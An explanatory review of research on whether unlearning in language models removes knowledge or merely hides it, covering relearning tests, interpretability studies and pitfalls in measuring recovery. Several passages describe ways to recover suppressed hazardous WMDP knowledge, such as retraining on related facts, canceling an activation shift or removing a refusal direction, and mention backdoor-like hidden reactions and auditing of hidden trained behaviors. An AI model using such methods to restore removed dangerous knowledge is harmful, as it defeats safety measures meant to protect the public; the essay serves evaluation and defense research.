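Researchers test whether knowledge is gone or just hidden by counting the training steps an unlearned model needs to regain its performance. The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* explains that the number is often small because most removal methods hardly change the weights. The structure behind the ability is still there, and a little training only has to reconnect it to the output.

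A small number of steps is hard to interpret by itself, however. Deeb and Roger regard the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with measuring relearning time. Ebbinghaus's own baseline, the first learning time, doesn't suit a network, which started from random weights and had to learn English along with everything else. Any capable model will learn a new fact faster than that. The fair comparison is with a model that has the same general education but never learned the removed material:

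savings = (never-taught model's steps − unlearned model's steps) ÷ never-taught model's steps

If the never-taught model needs 100 steps and the unlearned model needs 20, the savings are 80%. If both need 20, the savings are zero, even though the unlearned model learns just as quickly as in the first case.

Savings, or faster relearning, can occur because a model kept records of particular sentences or because it kept a general structure that makes those sentences easy to learn again. The choice of baseline matters especially when the model kept a general structure. A model that lost Spanish but still knows Italian will learn Spanish quickly, but so will a model that knows Italian and never saw Spanish. Compared with the model that never saw Spanish, the first may have no savings.

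### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Ordinary relearning tests have another weakness: they teach the model the answers. A model that gives the correct date after being retrained on it may have recovered an old memory or formed a new one. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

One dataset consists of major events of the 20th century and the years in which they happened. The researchers try to make a model unlearn all of these facts, then divide them at random into five groups of 157. They retrain the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. Learning that people first landed on the Moon in 1969 doesn't reveal when the Berlin Wall fell, so if the model is retrained on the first fact and then gives the right year for the second, that year must still have been stored in the weights.

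The test works because suppression tends to be general. A model that has learned to stop giving dates may start giving them again once it is trained to give some of them. Deeb and Roger also used plain sentences to remove the facts but multiple-choice questions to test for them, so a model couldn't pass merely by avoiding one format.

They tested three removal methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. They measured the result as a recovery rate:

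recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as removal had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This held for the dates, general-knowledge questions from separate subjects, and a filtered version of the WMDP questions on hazardous subjects. Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP because some of its questions rely on the same facts as others, and some test skills rather than facts.

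Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, but its accuracy on the dates after retraining was still high. So the need to protect useful knowledge doesn't explain why the facts survived.

The result was different for the fourth set, random names paired with random birth years, which the researchers taught the model shortly before removing them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods. Guessing would give at least 25% on four-option questions, so little had survived. Deeb and Roger suspect that brief extra training makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. If so, some removal methods may look better on TOFU, which also teaches its facts this way, than they would on knowledge from a model's original training.

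Deeb and Roger also tried their test on a model in which they knew the knowledge was only hidden. They trained it on random birthdays, changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they suppressed some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. This left the first half unchanged, so the information still had to be there. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and was 82% on other people's. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays raised accuracy on the other suppressed ones to 83%.

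This is a useful check because the model had to suppress certain people's birthdays, not birthdays in general. Deeb and Roger still expect their test to fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the network. Undoing one change would leave the others in place, so a model that stored and suppressed every fact separately might pass with all its knowledge intact.

Abstractions cause the opposite difficulty. To test whether a model has lost the ability to write code, a tester would need to train it on some coding exercises that teach nothing about the others, then test it on the others. But training on any coding exercises teaches coding, so an improvement on the rest wouldn't show whether the ability had survived. Deeb and Roger accept that their method can't test for skills like this.

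### The wording matters more than the subject

A relearning test can also miss hidden knowledge if the tester retrains the model on the wrong text. An earlier benchmark called BLUR found that text related to the forgotten subject brought back the most knowledge, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) traced part of that result to how BLUR measured recovery.

BLUR's sets of text differed in size, and the models went through each set once, so they trained for more steps on larger sets. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the highest recovery at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text brought back about as much knowledge as text about Harry.

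They then used TOFU to separate subject from wording. They made a model forget ten authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. One set of retraining text asked other questions about the same ten people, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, but of different authors. To measure how similar two sentences are in form, the researchers counted the fewest single-character changes that turn one into the other:

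similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence)

Turning "robin" into "raven" means changing three of the five letters, so the two words have a similarity of 0.4. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same people.

With all three removal methods in the study, the similarly worded questions brought back more of the forgotten names than the questions about the same people did. In one comparison, after removal by gradient ascent, the similarly worded questions brought back some names after a few steps, while the questions about the same people brought back none even after many.

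If the questions about the same people had worked, the model might only have repeated the names in the questions. The questions about other authors never mention those names, and a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is very unlikely to be guessed, so those answers must have come from memory. The result also shows that facts learned in a short period of extra training can survive removal, even though recovery rates for random birthdays were low.

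The finding suggests that the methods had partly taught the models to stop answering a certain form of question. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before removal, the names were less likely to return. A tester who can't recover a fact with one kind of text may therefore still recover it with another.

### Reading rules from a small network

All these tests infer what is in a model's weights from its behavior. In a small enough network, researchers can inspect the weights directly. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks that learn to recognize combinations of conditions. A typical network takes 16 true-or-false conditions as input and has four rules, each covering four of the conditions. It should answer yes if all four conditions of at least one rule are true.

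After training, the rules are visible in the weights. Some neurons have large positive weights on exactly the four conditions of a rule, and others cancel false alarms. Each rule is a small abstraction, so the experiment shows what happens when someone tries to remove one abstraction and keep similar ones.

The researchers removed one rule in three ways: by gradient ascent, by distillation on examples that don't involve the rule, and by the task-vector method. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target rule, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network. For each method, they chose versions that no longer recognized the target rule at all but still recognized the others.

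They then measured how far the pattern of weights for each rule had moved, on a scale where 0 means the same pattern and 1 means an unrelated one. They also counted how many passes through various training examples a network needed before it recognized at least 80% of the cases that fit the removed rule, up to a limit of 60:

| Removal method | Change in the rule's pattern | Retrained on the removed rule | Retrained on all rules | Retrained on the other rules only |
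|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 passes | 9 passes | 37 passes; 54% never recovered |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 passes | 10 passes | 14 passes; 17% never recovered |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 passes | None recovered | None recovered |

Gradient ascent and the task vector barely changed the stored rule, although a test of the networks' answers would have found no trace of it. The distilled networks had a new set of patterns. This alone would not prove that the rule was gone, because another network can store the same rule in different neurons, but the distilled networks were also slower to learn it.

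All three kinds of network learned the rule from examples, so a network's ability to learn something is no evidence that it remembers it. The distilled networks, which needed 17 passes, are the closest in this experiment to networks that never knew the rule. Compared with them, networks needed 59% fewer passes after gradient ascent and 41% fewer after the task vector.

The last column of the table is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge because the retraining used no examples of the removed rule. Kodama and colleagues tested whether random drift could explain the recovery. They compared the direction in which each group of weights moved during retraining with the line between its values before and after removal. On average, between 91% and 100% of the movement lay along that line. If four weights moved in a random direction, the figure would be about 42%.

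They conclude that retraining tends to restore the original pattern. That is probably right, but the percentages may make the effect look stronger than it is. The four conditions in a rule play the same role, so almost any training is likely to raise or lower their weights together. Removal and retraining would then move the weights along the same line even if the network had no tendency to return to its original state. The return of the rule itself is better evidence for their conclusion.

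### Looking inside language models

Nobody can read a language model's weights completely, so researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to find the right answer in the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activity, though the model may not use it. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the information is gone. The unlearning method RMU, for example, disturbs the activity, so a probe can fail even if the facts are still in the weights. According to Deeb and Roger, probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, yet attackers have still obtained the removed information from such models.

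Inspectors also have to decide which parts of the network to check. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspect in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that removed knowledge returns partly because most unlearning methods overlook the embedding layer, which holds the model's starting numbers for each word.

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic studied publicly available models that developers had tried to make forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They compared each neuron with the same neuron before unlearning and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge.

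A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives figures for the study. When the models had to choose among four answers by letter, some scored close to 25%. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

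The report describes two ways the models hid answers. In some models, any text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's calculations. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden reaction that a certain kind of input sets off. This group included the models that looked most successful on the ordinary test. In others, including those treated with gradient ascent and NPO, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers and then be replaced by another near the end.

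Two other unlearning methods had shifted the model's activity in one common direction on all the cybersecurity questions. When the researchers canceled this shift, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. The gain is unlikely to be new learning, because the correction was the same for every question and so couldn't contain hundreds of different answers. The model must have produced them from what its weights already held, either by recalling stored facts or by working the answers out from other knowledge.

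It is harder to show by inspection that a particular fact is gone, because a fact has no single location. According to the same report, researchers in the companion study had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a fact in 15 of 18 cases. When they interfered with the neurons linked to the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. An ordinary test would count the fact as forgotten, but the model had evidently retained the information that the author was a famous Latin American writer.

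Neuron readings have also helped to uncover hidden behavior in models. In a blind trial, an AI auditor tried to identify behavior that other people had trained into 58 models. It succeeded in 40% of its audits when it had only the models' answers, in 61% when it could also test the main direction in which training had changed a model, and in 75% when it had neuron readings as well. These behaviors were recently added habits, which may be easier to find than old facts that someone tried to remove. The trial still shows that inspecting a model's internals can reveal things that its answers alone do not, although inspection also misses a good deal.

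### False signs of recovery

Some apparent recoveries aren't real, and the simplest cause is guessing. Suppose an original model scores 80% on four-option questions and the unlearned model returns to 70.4%, a recovery rate of 88%. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31%. If the tester first subtracts 25 points from both scores, the 88% rate falls to 83%. The correction doesn't change the conclusion here, but with the same original score it would lower a reported recovery rate of 40% to about 13%.

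Testers can also mistake lucky guesses for remaining knowledge if they report the best of many measurements. Deeb and Roger ran their test on a model that had never seen the random birthdays, and its highest accuracy was 31.2%, or 49 out of 157. Random guessing would do that well about one time in 20, so the score is unsurprising as the best of several dozen results. Without this comparison, a tester might have taken the six points above chance as a sign of remaining knowledge.

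Questions that anyone can answer from their wording are a larger problem for the finding about the 14 models. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-choice questions. General knowledge is enough to answer 200 of them, and the original model knows another 300 from studying the subject. It guesses the remaining 500, for a total of 625 right. A model that never studied the subject would also answer the 200 easy questions and guess the rest. It would get about 306, or 49%, of those same 625 questions right. So a model that still answers "most of the questions it had known" may do only slightly better than one with no hidden knowledge.

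The real share of easy questions may be much smaller. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which were trained without most of the hazardous material, scored at chance on WMDP's biology questions when they rated each answer separately. That makes guesswork a less likely explanation, though those questions covered another subject and the models differed in size and design. The best check would be to give the cybersecurity questions to a model trained without the hazardous cybersecurity material, and to count only the questions that the unlearned model gets right and this model gets wrong.

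A drop in refusals can also look like recovered knowledge. The post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested whether six methods hide biology knowledge by teaching models to refuse. It found a clear internal direction for refusal in only one of the unlearned models, and removing that direction cut the model's refusal rate from 98% to 0%. But a model that stops refusing hasn't necessarily regained any knowledge. Its answers may be wrong, so testers have to count only the correct ones.

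### Which model should be the baseline?

Testing a model that was never taught the material would expose most of these false signs, because that model also guesses, benefits from easy questions and learns from further training. Palmeri and Flanery's students, who classified dot patterns without any training, served the same purpose in research on amnesia. The comparison is fair only if both models have the same design, general training and retraining. A tester who takes the best of several dozen results for one model has to do the same for the other.

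A tester should compare the model with a "never taught" baseline, which is a model trained without the listed examples if the goal was to remove those examples, or without the whole subject if the goal was to remove knowledge of it. A tester who used the first baseline to check whether knowledge was removed could miss nearly all the knowledge that remained.

The largest systems rarely have a comparison model that was never trained on the facts, because building one would mean repeating the training. Deeb and Roger had one only for the invented birthdays. For the real facts, they compared the unlearned model with the original, which shows how much of the lost accuracy came back but not how well a model never trained on them would have done after the same retraining. They took care to choose unrelated facts, so a large error is unlikely for dates. It would be a bigger concern for a subject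 like biology, where one fact often helps predict another.

Slow relearning can also be misleading. In Kodama and colleagues' experiment, the distilled networks never learned the removed rule, even when they trained on examples of all the rules together. They had settled on patterns for the other rules that left little room for another. Some defenses for language models are designed to make further training difficult. A model with such a defense might take longer to give the right answers than a model that was never taught them, which would make its savings negative even though the knowledge was still in its weights. Deeb and Roger tested one of these defenses and, by searching more thoroughly for a way to retrain the model, raised its accuracy to the level that the original reached with further training.

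A tester can check that a test detects hidden knowledge by also running it on a model known to hide some, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays they had locked into the first half of the layers. If the test doesn't detect the knowledge there, a negative result on another model is very weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.
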